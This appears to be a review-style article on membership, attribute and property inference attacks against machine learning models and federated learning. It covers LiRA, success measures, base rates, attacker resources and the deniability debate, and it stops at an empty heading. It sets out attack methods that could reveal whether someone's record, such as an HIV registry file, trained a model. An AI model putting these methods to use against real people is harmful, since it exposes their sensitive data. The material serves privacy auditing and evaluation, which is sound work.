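# How membership and attribute inference attacks change with training set size, number of classes and number of federated participants

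## Membership inference, attribute inference and federated learning

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker holds a record, such as one patient's file, and tries to work out from a machine learning model whether that record was in its training data. In attribute inference, the attacker knows only part of a record and uses the model to guess a missing value. Researchers first showed both attacks on small models, and those results may not hold for a model trained on a thousand times as much data. In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one model together without pooling their records, which complicates matters further because an attacker may be able to watch the training as well as the finished model.

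Membership matters most when everyone in a training set has something in common. Suppose a hospital network keeps a registry of people with HIV and trains a model on it to choose drug doses. Someone who learns that a neighbour's file was in the training set has learned the neighbour's diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer points out in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) that this is true even if the records have no field for the disease. He is still sceptical, because training sets rarely cover a whole population. An attacker who knows only the neighbour's age, job and postcode may find a matching record that belongs to somebody else, so the neighbour can plausibly deny being in the registry. This objection is strong when the attacker has only those three facts, but it weakens if the attacker has the entire file, since two people rarely have identical medical histories.

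Membership inference was used on genetic data before it was used on neural networks. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that an analyst can tell whether one person's DNA is in a pool of many people's. At each of about 500,000 points where human genomes commonly vary, they checked whether the person's genotype was closer to the pool's frequencies or to those of a reference population. Each point carries almost no information, but combining them identified people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. Genetics studies had been publishing such pooled frequencies freely. According to Church, Heeney and colleagues (2009), in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by closing public access to them for the studies they funded.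 Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) presented the first membership attack on neural networks in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*.

### The membership game

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) sets out the usual definition of membership inference as a game. A challenger draws n records at random from a population and trains a target model on them. The challenger then flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks one of the n training records at random (a member); on tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population (a non-member, barring a chance repeat). The attacker receives the record and access to the target model, and guesses how the coin landed. Blind guessing is right half the time. Yeom and colleagues score the attacker by membership advantage, which is the share of members the attacker calls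 members minus the share of non-members the attacker calls members.

Members and non-members must come from the same population. If they differ in some visible way, an attacker can tell them apart without using the model, and the test no longer measures leakage. Drawing the fresh record only from outside the training set, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) does, can introduce such a difference, as *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) shows. If half of all records in a population are identical, that common record is almost certain to be in the training set, so it will almost never be drawn as the fresh one. An attacker who answers "member" on seeing it and "non-member" otherwise has an advantage of nearly one half without querying the model. Yeom and colleagues avoid this by drawing the fresh record from the whole population.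 On real data with few duplicates, the two versions hardly differ.

The challenger in this game picks records at random, so the game measures the risk to an average member. Salem and colleagues note that the risk to outliers can be much higher.

### From a loss cutoff to a likelihood ratio

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. For a classifier, a model that sorts records into classes, the usual loss on a record is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Training lowers the loss on the training records in particular, so members tend to have lower losses than non-members. A loss-threshold attack queries the target model once on a record and calls the record a member if the loss is below a cutoff.

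Yeom and colleagues linked such attacks to overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training data than on new data. They analysed a close relative of the loss-threshold attack, which answers "non-member" with a probability proportional to the loss. They proved that its membership advantage equals the generalisation gap (average loss on new data minus average loss on training data) divided by the largest possible loss. A large gap therefore guarantees some leakage, but a small gap does not rule it out. They also built a training method that generalises almost as well as an ordinary one, yet lets an attacker who knows how the method works identify the training data.

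The loss-threshold attack is weakened by applying one cutoff to every record. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and compared the losses on the same image when it was in the training set and when it was not. Some images had a low loss either way, so a low loss on them is not evidence of membership. Others had a high loss unless the model had trained on them.

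Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, replaces the common cutoff with a test fitted to each record. It runs as follows.

1. The attacker collects data from the same population and trains many models that imitate the target. These are reference models (many papers call them shadow models). Half of them train on the record in question and half do not.
2. For each reference model the attacker notes p, the probability it gives to the record's correct class, and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). This is the loss on another scale, chosen because the values of φ follow a bell curve fairly closely and raw losses do not.
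3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record, with mean μᵢₙ and standard deviation σᵢₙ, and another to the values from models trained without it, with μₒᵤₜ and σₒᵤₜ.
4. The attacker queries the target model, computes its φ for the record, and takes the ratio of the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = density(φ; μᵢₙ, σᵢₙ) / density(φ; μₒᵤₜ, σₒᵤₜ)

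5. If Λ exceeds a chosen cutoff, the attacker calls the record a member. A higher cutoff means fewer false accusations and fewer members found.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the target model gives φ = 5.5 for two different records, a probability of about 0.996 in each case. A loss-threshold attack has to treat the two records alike. Suppose also that all the curves have a standard deviation of 1. One record is unusual, and its curves centre on 6 with the record in training and on 3 without it. The likelihood ratio is then about 20, which is good evidence of membership. The other record is typical, and its curves centre on 6.2 and 6.0, so the ratio is about 0.9, which is very little evidence either way.

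LiRA's design is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics by which a likelihood ratio test is the best possible test at any given false positive rate. LiRA is only partly optimal in this sense, because it uses the loss on one record instead of the whole model and assumes normal distributions. Even so, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is widely regarded as the state of the art at very low false positive rates among attacks that use only a model's outputs.

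The attack requires a lot of computation. The same reference models can be used to test every record, provided that each record is in half of the training sets, but many models are needed. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for CIFAR-10 at about six minutes each, or roughly a day in total. The same procedure would be far less practical for a model that took months to train. They also offer an offline variant that needs less computation because it trains only the models without the record, then checks whether the target's confidence is unusually high for a non-member. With the same number of reference models, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full attack's.

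### Attribute inference and property inference

Suppose the attacker has a registry patient's file that includes the patient's dose but not their smoking status. In the standard procedure, which Yeom and colleagues describe, the attacker fills in each possible value, queries the model, and measures how far the prediction is from the known dose. If the model predicts 40 milligrams for a smoker and 55 for a non-smoker, and the patient takes 54, "non-smoker" fits better. The attacker also weights each value by how common it is in the population and picks the one with the best combined score. Domingo-Ferrer mentions that the attacker could instead run a membership test on each completed version of the file and keep the version that looks most like a member.

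The attacker can guess correctly even if the model leaked nothing about this patient. If smokers in general need lower doses, a good model will have learned that, and the same guess would succeed on patients who were never in the registry. Shokri and colleagues argue that no developer of a useful model can prevent such inferences, because the correlation holds for the whole population. Yeom and colleagues therefore define attribute advantage as the attacker's success rate on members minus the success rate on fresh records. The attack can also be compared with imputation, which fills in the value from knowledge of the population without access to the model.

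In property inference, the attacker wants to learn a trait of the training data as a whole. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) treats this as an attack on the distribution behind the training set, whereas membership and attribute inference target single records. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) gives the usual formal version, in which a group makes up either a smaller or a larger fraction of the training data and the attacker must tell which. In the registry example, an attacker would use membership inference to find out whether Anna's file was included, attribute inference to find out whether she smokes given the rest of her file, and property inference to find out whether 20% or 40% of the patients smoke.

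Domingo-Ferrer sees little danger to individuals in property inference, except when the training data on a phone consist of its owner's health measurements. A property of the dataset is then a fact about the owner. This situation is common in federated learning.

### How federated learning works

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning as a way to train a model on data that stay on people's phones. In each round of training, a server sends the current model to a selection of participants, each participant computes a change to the model from its own records, and the server averages the changes into a new model. The participants may be a handful of hospitals with large databases or millions of phones with a little data each.

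Write wₜ for the model's parameters in round t, nₖ for the number of records that participant k holds, and n for the total over the participants in the round. Each participant computes a gradient gₖ, which lists how the average loss on its records changes as each parameter changes. The server then takes a step of size η against the weighted average:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ / n) gₖ

This version is called FedSGD. In FedAvg, the other main version, each participant takes many such steps on its own data before sending anything, and the server averages the resulting models with the same weights. A participant that goes through its 600 records five times in batches of 10 takes 300 steps per round. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to reduce communication, and it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. An observer of a FedSGD update receives the gradient of a known model on the participant's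 records, while an observer of a FedAvg update receives the net result of many steps through intermediate models that the participant never sends to the server.

In federated learning, raw records stay on the device, but one participant's update can reveal what they contain. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. For each vocabulary word, common designs for such a model have at least one parameter whose gradient is non-zero only if that word occurs in the input. Anyone who inspects the update can therefore see which words the phone's owner has typed.

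Their remedy, secure aggregation, is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the participants' updates. In its simplest form, every pair of participants agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two participants hold the values 5 and 7 and agree on a mask of 40, they send 45 and −33, which still sum to 12. In the real protocol, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed maximum so that each masked value looks random on its own. The server can still compute the sum if up to a third of the participants drop out. It can tell that somebody typed a word, but not who. However, it still sees the sum and the finished model, and a sum over very few participants hides little. With only two, either one can subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's. Bonawitz and colleagues' guarantee covers an honest-but-curious server, which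 follows the protocol but analyses what it receives, and one that misreports who has dropped out, but they leave arbitrary misbehaviour to later work.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the output of training. It adds enough randomness to the training procedure that replacing one record (or, in some versions, one participant) changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Yeom and colleagues proved that membership advantage then cannot exceed e^ε − 1. This limits the advantage to about 0.105 at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 1 the bound is 1.72, which has no effect because the advantage can never be more than 1.

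### The quantities that grow

Five quantities describe the scale of a system under attack.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | records in the training set |
| C | classes the model distinguishes |
| S = n/C | examples per class, when classes are equal in size |
| N | participants in federated training |
| B | records per batch, the group from which one gradient is computed |

C and S follow the notation of *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024). Other papers use these letters differently. For instance, McMahan and colleagues write C for the fraction of participants that takes part in a round and K for the number of participants.

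Changing one of these quantities can change another. Carlini and colleagues trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on the same number from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The training set size n was therefore the same, but the number of images per class, S, fell from 2,500 to 250. Similarly, a federated system that recruits more phones usually gains records as well as participants. A report that an attack weakened "at scale" is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows which quantities changed and which stayed fixed.

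To judge whether an attack reported at small scale threatens a particular large system, a reader can first check how success was measured, because an attack with a respectable average may identify nobody with confidence. The next consideration is what the attacker is assumed to have, since reference models require data and computing power that a real attacker may lack. The reader can then consider the effect of n, treating language models separately, followed by the effects of C and S. For attribute inference, the test is whether an attacker can infer more with the model than by imputation alone. In a federated system, the number of participants, N, also matters, as do the conditions under which a larger N gives no protection. Finally, the reader can look for individual records that stay exposed even where the attack fails on average.

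## Choosing a measure of attack success

Two rates describe the result of a membership attack at a given cutoff, whether the attack scores records by loss or by likelihood ratio. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. A looser cutoff raises both. The usual measures of success all summarise these two rates, but the same attack on the same model can look harmless by one measure and worrying by another.

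### Accuracy, advantage and AUC

Membership advantage is TPR minus FPR. When half the tested records are members, accuracy equals one half plus half the advantage. Both measures give equal weight to missed members and false positives. An attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% therefore has the same advantage (0.2) and accuracy (60%) as one with a TPR of 20% and no false positives. But 40% of the records that the first attack labels as members are non-members, while all those the second labels as members are members.

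Carlini and colleagues ran the loss-threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 model, and it was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its predictions of membership should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. The attack was therefore good at identifying images that the model had not been trained on, but practically useless for showing that an image was in the training set.

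AUC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the cutoff varies. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. AUC averages TPR over every FPR, so it includes cutoffs that no real attacker would use, where the attacker would label most non-members as members. An attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC of about 0.5005, yet on a training set of a million people it exposes a thousand of them.

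This also happens with real attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports attacks on a CIFAR-10 model trained with standard precautions against overfitting. One offline version of LiRA had an AUC of 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, but at an FPR of 0.1% it found 1.48% of members, about 15 times as many as guessing would. An attack that used a single cutoff for all records had a higher AUC, 0.56, but found only 0.11% of members at the same FPR, roughly what guessing would find. An AUC near 0.5 on a large model is therefore weak evidence that nobody is exposed.

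A high AUC can also mislead. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks on CIFAR-10 that both reach an AUC of about 0.81, but one, GradNorm, fails at low false positive rates. GradNorm's AUC came from the model's low confidence on the particular non-members in that test.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full curve on a logarithmic scale. The TPR at a low FPR measures the share of members an attacker can identify while making few false accusations. It gives no information about the members below the cutoff, and it depends on the FPR chosen. As a compromise, *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) also reports a truncated AUC, which averages over only part of the FPR range. The choice of measure can change which attack ranks first. In that paper, an attack that predicts a separate cutoff for each record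 was clearly best at low FPR, but another attack had a higher full AUC on CIFAR-10.

### Precision and the base rate

None of these measures gives the probability that an accusation is correct. That is precision, and it depends on the base rate π, the share of members among the records the attacker tests:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Take an attack with a TPR of 1% and an FPR of 0.1%, and let the attacker test 100,000 records.

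| | Half are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members tested | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Members accused | 500 | 10 |
| Non-members tested | 50,000 | 99,000 |
| Non-members accused | 50 | 99 |
| Precision | 91% | 9% |

The attack has the same TPR, FPR, advantage and AUC in both columns, but the number of non-members it could wrongly flag differs. Using odds makes the calculation quicker. The odds that a flagged record is a member are the odds before the attack multiplied by TPR/FPR. That ratio is 10 here, so even odds become 10 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 10.

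Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*. They trained networks on 10,000 records and tested attacks on pools with 0.1 to 10 non-members per member. One of their datasets, Purchase-100X, holds about 300,000 shoppers' purchase histories. They compared the loss-threshold attack and Shokri and colleagues' original attack with two of their own, Merlin and Morgan. Merlin adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises. Training tends to leave a member near a low point of the loss, so most small changes raise it, whereas a non-member's loss is as likely to fall as to rise. Morgan classifies a record as a member only if its Merlin count is high and its loss is low but not extremely low, because a loss near zero often just means the record is easy to classify.

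For each pool, the researchers chose cutoffs on separate data to make precision as high as possible. The results on Purchase-100X were as follows.

| Attack | Precision, 1 non-member per member | Precision, 10 non-members per member |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-threshold | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 73.4% | 33.1% |
| Merlin | 93.4% | 69.7% |
| Morgan | 98.0% | 97.5% |

A stricter cutoff could not fix the loss-threshold attack, because any cutoff that caught members also caught the nearly 10% of non-members whose loss was exactly zero. Measured by membership advantage, however, it was much better than Morgan, scoring up to 62% compared with 0.1%. An advantage of 0.1% over 10,000 members is about ten people, but Morgan's predictions that those ten were members were nearly always right.

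These target models were heavily overfitted, with 100% accuracy on training data and 71% on new data, so the result is better evidence about measures of attack success than about the risk to a well-trained model. When Jayaraman and colleagues trained the models with differential privacy, the best attack's precision was about 48% with two non-members per member, compared with 33% for random guessing. With ten non-members per member, it was 17%, compared with 9%.

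Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR to precision because the base rate is often unknown. Jayaraman and colleagues prefer to report precision too, because advantage can badly overstate the threat when members are rare. Reporting TPR and FPR can address both concerns, since a reader can use them with a system's base rate to calculate precision.

The FPR in that calculation should be one that an attacker can achieve. Researchers often set the cutoff using the target model's scores on records whose membership they already know, but an attacker has to set it on reference models and hope that it transfers to the target. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tested this on the CIFAR-10 model with precautions against overfitting. Cutoffs meant to give an FPR of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average, with wide variation between target models. LiRA's precision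 averaged 98% when 50% of the records were members, 91% when 10% were, and 67% when 1% were.

### Base rates in a growing training set

Jayaraman and colleagues expect the base rate to be far below one half in most practical scenarios. Their example is a model trained on patients admitted to hospital in an epidemic, where the non-members are the rest of the city. But the base rate rises as a training set grows to cover more of a fixed population.

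Suppose a health service with a million patients trains a model on 10,000 of them, later on 100,000, and then on 500,000. An attacker who tests patients at random faces base rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. If TPR stayed at 1% and FPR at 0.1%, precision would rise from 9% to 53% to 91%. But larger training sets usually weaken the attack itself, which lowers precision.

The rise in precision does not mean that the model leaks more. At 10% coverage, an attacker who ignored the model and accused patients at random would be right 10% of the time, which is higher than the attack's 9% precision at 1% coverage. Precision therefore has to be compared with the base rate, whereas the ratio TPR/FPR isolates the model's contribution.

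A larger training set does not always mean a higher base rate, either. A company that expands into a new country adds customers to its training data, but it also adds people whom an attacker might test. The base rate also depends on what the attacker already knows. If an attacker knows that a neighbour attended one of two similar clinics, and that one of them supplied all its records for training, the chance that the neighbour's record was used is about 50%, however small the clinics are.

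### The deniability argument

The most developed case against taking these attacks seriously comes from Domingo-Ferrer's research group, which also carried out the re-evaluation of LiRA. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) list five conditions for a genuine threat. The training data must allow an attacker to establish a sensitive fact without doubt, the target model must not be overfitted and must have competitive accuracy, and the attack must be reliable and require only reasonable resources. They reviewed 13 attacks across 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and no attack met all of the last four conditions.

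Their standard for reliability is a precision of at least 95% when 10% of the records tested are members. This requires the TPR to be at least 171 times the FPR, so at an FPR of 0.1% the attack must find about 17% of members. Only 16 of the 61 combinations met the standard. LiRA met it on a dataset of Texas hospital patients, with a TPR of 33.2%, but not on shopping records, where its TPR was 4.1%.

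Much of this is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it is weaker evidence about what the attacks could do, because few researchers had tried them on suitable models. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, only seven used a target model that was competitive and not overfitted.

The condition on training data rests on what Jebreel and colleagues call the membership paradox. Its first half is Domingo-Ferrer's objection that people can deny being in a training set that covers only part of a population. Its second half is that if the set covers the whole population, everybody already knows who is in it, so the attack reveals nothing.

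The first half depends on how likely it is that somebody else matches. Domingo-Ferrer notes that denial becomes more plausible as the sample shrinks relative to the population, so it becomes less plausible as a training set grows. But even a small sample may give little protection. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, showed that an analyst can estimate the chance that a match is correct from a sample as small as 1% of the population. In samples of US census data, when their method rated a person more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time. The researcher Latanya Sweeney had earlier found the medical records of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts, from his postcode, birth date and gender. Rocher and colleagues estimated a 77% chance that her match was correct,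 which would have risen to 99.8% if the records had also included his number of children. They also estimated that 15 such attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

Rocher and colleagues studied released records, where anyone can see that a match exists. An attacker with only a model has to infer that a match exists, which adds a second source of error. If a record is 95% likely to belong to the right person and the membership accusation is 91% likely to be correct, the attacker is right about the person roughly 86% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. This leaves room for denial, but much less than the paradox suggests.

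The second half of the paradox fails when membership is itself sensitive, because "the whole population" can then mean two things. An HIV registry might cover every patient in a region, but a neighbour who does not know a person's diagnosis cannot deduce from this that the person is in it. To the neighbour, the relevant population is everybody in the region, so the attacker needs a record that is unique in the region but does not need a training set that covers it. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership of an addiction treatment programme, for example, can be a privacy violation in itself. Their argument is much stronger for a model trained on ordinary customers or public photographs, where membership alone reveals little.

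An inference may also do harm without being nearly certain. A court might require 95% certainty, but an insurer or a blackmailer could act on much less. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that less certain inferences can provide leads for investigation, though they think the remaining doubt substantially protects the person.

Deniability matters less when the developer runs the attack as an audit, because the developer already knows who the members are and wants to know whether the training procedure leaks information about them. The difficulty of training reference models is also less of an objection, since the developer has the data and the training code. Tobaben and colleagues describe attacks as giving lower bounds on leakage, which complement the upper bounds from differential privacy. An audit can therefore show that information leaks, but it can't rule out leakage that the attack it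 used failed to find. Jebreel and colleagues warn that developers who treat audit results as a measure of real-world harm may reduce accuracy by adding unnecessary defences. This is a good reason to estimate harm separately, using a realistic base rate, but not to stop auditing.

### How many records a low false positive rate requires

An FPR of 0.1% means that the attack wrongly labels one non-member in a thousand as a member, so a small test can't measure it precisely. Tobaben and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals for the uncertainty in TPR, and the same method works for FPR. If an attack labels x of m non-members as members, the 95% interval runs from the 2.5% point of a Beta(x, m − x + 1) distribution to the 97.5% point of a Beta(x + 1, m − x) distribution. In each row below, the observed FPR is exactly 0.1%.

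| Non-members tested | Wrongly accused | 95% interval for FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0025% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.081% to 0.12% |

An attack with a TPR of 1%, tested on 1,000 non-members, could have a precision anywhere from 64% to 99.7% when half the records are members, even if the TPR were known exactly. About 10,000 non-members are enough to estimate the FPR to within roughly a factor of two. A test with no false positives needs about 3,700 non-members to show that the FPR is below 0.1%.

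An FPR of 0.001% requires a hundred times as many, about 370,000, and CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images in total. In a test on 25,000 non-members, a single false positive is already an FPR of 0.004%, so a result "at 0.001%" is a result with no false positives. The true FPR could still be as high as 0.015%. At that rate, an attack with a TPR of 4% would have a precision of 73% at a base rate of 1%, even though the observed precision was 100%. These intervals also assume that the researchers fixed the cutoff before looking at the test records. If they chose it to eliminate false positives on those same records, the uncertainty is greater.

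Attack results still vary from one training run to another when records are added. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* repeated its CIFAR-10 experiment twelve times, changing only the random seeds. With cutoffs set for an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one repetition but only 367 (7.6%) in all twelve. A developer who wants to know which people are exposed, not just how many, therefore needs to test several training runs.

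## Checking what the attacker is assumed to know

A reported TPR applies to an attacker with particular resources. Researchers usually give the attacker data from the same distribution as the training set, the target model's training recipe, enough computing power to train reference models, and examples of every class. Some also provide a list of known members. To test the attack, researchers need clean non-members from the same population as the members. This is easy to arrange for a model trained on 25,000 small images, because the researchers split the data and train the target themselves. Someone attacking a large commercial model has to find all of this elsewhere.

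### Data from the training distribution

Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, point out that current attacks train each reference model on about n records, where n is the size of the target's training set. Using overlapping subsets can keep the total to about 2n. An attacker would then need about 50,000 images for a target trained on 25,000, but about ten million patient records for a target trained on five million, which few attackers could obtain.

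Suitable reference data is hard to find for language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The data should come from the same distribution as the training data but hardly overlap with it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that developers tend to collect everything available on the web, so two independently built collections share much of their text. If the reference model has also trained on the document in question, it will have a low loss on it too, and comparing the two models' losses won't help show whether the document was in the target model's training data. Duan and colleagues tried several public models as references for Pythia, a family of open language models. Most worked poorly, and combining them all did not help.

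The requirement is easier to meet for fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a smaller dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses the public base model as the reference. The attacker runs the text through both models and checks the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. It is evidence of membership if fine-tuning still raised the probability of the correct tokens there. The attacker needs no reference data and trains nothing. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its own notes therefore can't rely on the size of the base model's training set to keep attackers from building a reference.

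### How many reference records an attack can need

It might seem that an attacker never needs much more data than the developer used. Haghifam and colleagues proved that this is false in a simple setting, estimating the mean of a normal distribution. Each of n people contributes a record of d numbers, drawn from a population with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The developer releases a noisy average:

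μ̂ = (average of the n records) + ρZ

Z is random noise with the same covariance as the data, and ρ sets its size. The attacker sees μ̂, one person's record X, and m reference records from the same population, and must decide whether X was among the n. The attack counts as successful if it has a TPR of at least 51% with an FPR of at most 49%, which is a very low standard.

An attacker who knows the population exactly can succeed once d is at least of the order of n + n²ρ². Haghifam and colleagues proved that an attacker who has to learn about the population from reference records then needs at least

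m ≳ n + n²ρ²

of them, where ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". If n is 10,000 and ρ is 0.1, the second term is 1,000,000, so the attacker needs on the order of a hundred times as many records as the developer used. The release stays more informative than a single record as long as ρ is below about 1, so the requirement can approach n².

The attacker needs more data because the attacker's task is harder. To compute an average, the developer doesn't have to know how the numbers vary. The attacker wants to know whether X and the released average deviate from the population mean in the same direction, and the best test compares this quantity with a cutoff:

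(X − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ̂ − μ)

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the population varies widely. Suppose each record contains a person's income in dollars and a thousand blood measurements. Without the correction, a chance match on income could outweigh the evidence from all the blood measurements. The proof uses populations with many such high-variance directions, hidden among combinations of the numbers. Since m reference records span at most m directions, an attacker with too few records must miss some of them. If the attacker knows Σ but not μ, the number of reference records needed near the threshold for d falls to the order of n or 1/ρ², whichever is smaller. In the example, that is about 100 records instead of a million.

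The theorem rules out only a single attack that works on all populations of this kind, so it does not identify any one release that is safe from every attacker with little data. It also does not show that attacks on neural networks need n² reference records, and LiRA gets useful results with about 2n. If the added noise is no larger than the ordinary sampling error (ρ at most 1/√n), the theorem's bound is only of order n.

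The theorem does give a reason to be cautious about audits that find little risk. According to Haghifam and colleagues, the usual attacks use reference data only to set the cutoff, and they gain little from having many more than n records. An attack that also used knowledge of the population to compute the score could be stronger. An audit with 2n records may therefore understate what a competitor with a much larger customer database could do. The theorem also suggests less risk from an outsider with only a few records, who may be unable to carry out an attack that works with full knowledge of the population.

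### The training recipe and the cost of reference models

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing the training recipe helps an attacker. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's training data and code. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training with some documents swapped in. To choose these, they paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin to decide which one in each pair to insert. Their main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the inserted document once.

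The institute's original run used the same data in the same order, apart from the swapped documents, so it served as a perfect reference that no real attacker would have. With this reference, the attack reached an AUC of 0.767. A reference trained by the same recipe but with the data in a different order kept 92% of the advantage over guessing, or an AUC of about 0.75. Without any reference, attacks stayed within 0.07 of guessing.

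Banaei and colleagues also calculated how many matched pairs a statistical test would need for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data. The test needed 13 pairs with the perfect reference, 14 with the retrained one and 87 with a published checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before the final stage). Knowing the recipe therefore greatly reduced the number of pairs needed, but an attacker can know it only if the developer publishes it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that even models with public weights, such as Llama and Qwen, come without their training data.

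Even with the perfect reference, the attack found only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1% when it used one cutoff for all types of document. Separate cutoffs for each type raised this to 16.5%. Inserting some scientific papers had made the model better even at scientific papers it had never seen. This general improvement (0.042 in log-likelihood per token) was larger than the extra effect of having trained on a particular paper (0.023). An attacker who ignored it would mistake many non-member papers for members, and the attacker needs non-members of the same type to correct for it.

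Reference models also take more compute to train as the target grows. Jebreel and colleagues class any attack that trains two or more extra models as high-cost, and consider an attack disproportionate if it takes as much compute as training the target. This standard is reasonable for a lone attacker, but less so for a government or a rival developer. Attack success also depends on the number of reference models, so a weak result with one or two is poor evidence about an attacker who can train many.

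### Examples of every class

An attacker may have plenty of data but none from the class they want to test. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model was trained on child sexual abuse images, which the auditor cannot legally possess. This problem is likely more common in systems with thousands of classes, some of them rare or confidential, than in a ten-class experiment.

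The researchers trained a target model on half of the images in CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 broad classes. The attacker received the other half with one class removed, trained 16 reference models for the offline version of LiRA, and was tested on the missing class. They repeated this for each class. At an FPR of 1%, LiRA found on average 1.4% of members, little better than the 1% expected from guessing, and did about as well as a loss-threshold attack.

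LiRA fails here because a reference model trained without a class assigns that class a probability of almost zero. Any confidence the target model assigns to that class then looks like evidence of membership, even for images the target never trained on. RMIA, another reference-model attack, often did even worse.

Quantile regression, the other approach they tested, worked better. The attacker queries the target on known non-members and trains one small network to predict, from an image's features, the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. The attacker classifies an image as a member if its score is above this predicted cutoff. The score is the gap between the target's two highest outputs, so the attacker doesn't need the correct label. Features that predict the cutoff in one class can also predict it in another. This attack found 3.8% of members on average, and up to 11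 times as many as LiRA in a single class.

| Data | Missing from the attacker's data | Result at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | 1 of 20 | 3.8% TPR, compared with 1.4% for LiRA |
| ImageNet | 100 to 900 of 1,000 | about 3.8% TPR on the missing classes |
| Texas hospital records | 10 of 100 | up to 2 times RMIA's TPR |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 2 of 20 | up to 6 times RMIA's TPR |

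On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack's TPR over all classes was 9.0% when the attacker had all the data and 3.9% when the attacker had only ten images per class. Having too few examples therefore weakened the attack about as much as missing classes did.

The advantage over reference models is convincing on average, but the multiples for single classes are less certain. Each broad class in CIFAR-100 had only 500 non-members for testing, so an FPR of 1% means five false positives, and the true rate could be between about 0.3% and 2.3%. The attack is also weak in absolute terms. Its precision is about 79% when half of the tested records are members, and less than 4% when 1% are. Missing classes therefore give some protection against current attacks, though less than LiRA's failure suggests.

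### A list of true members

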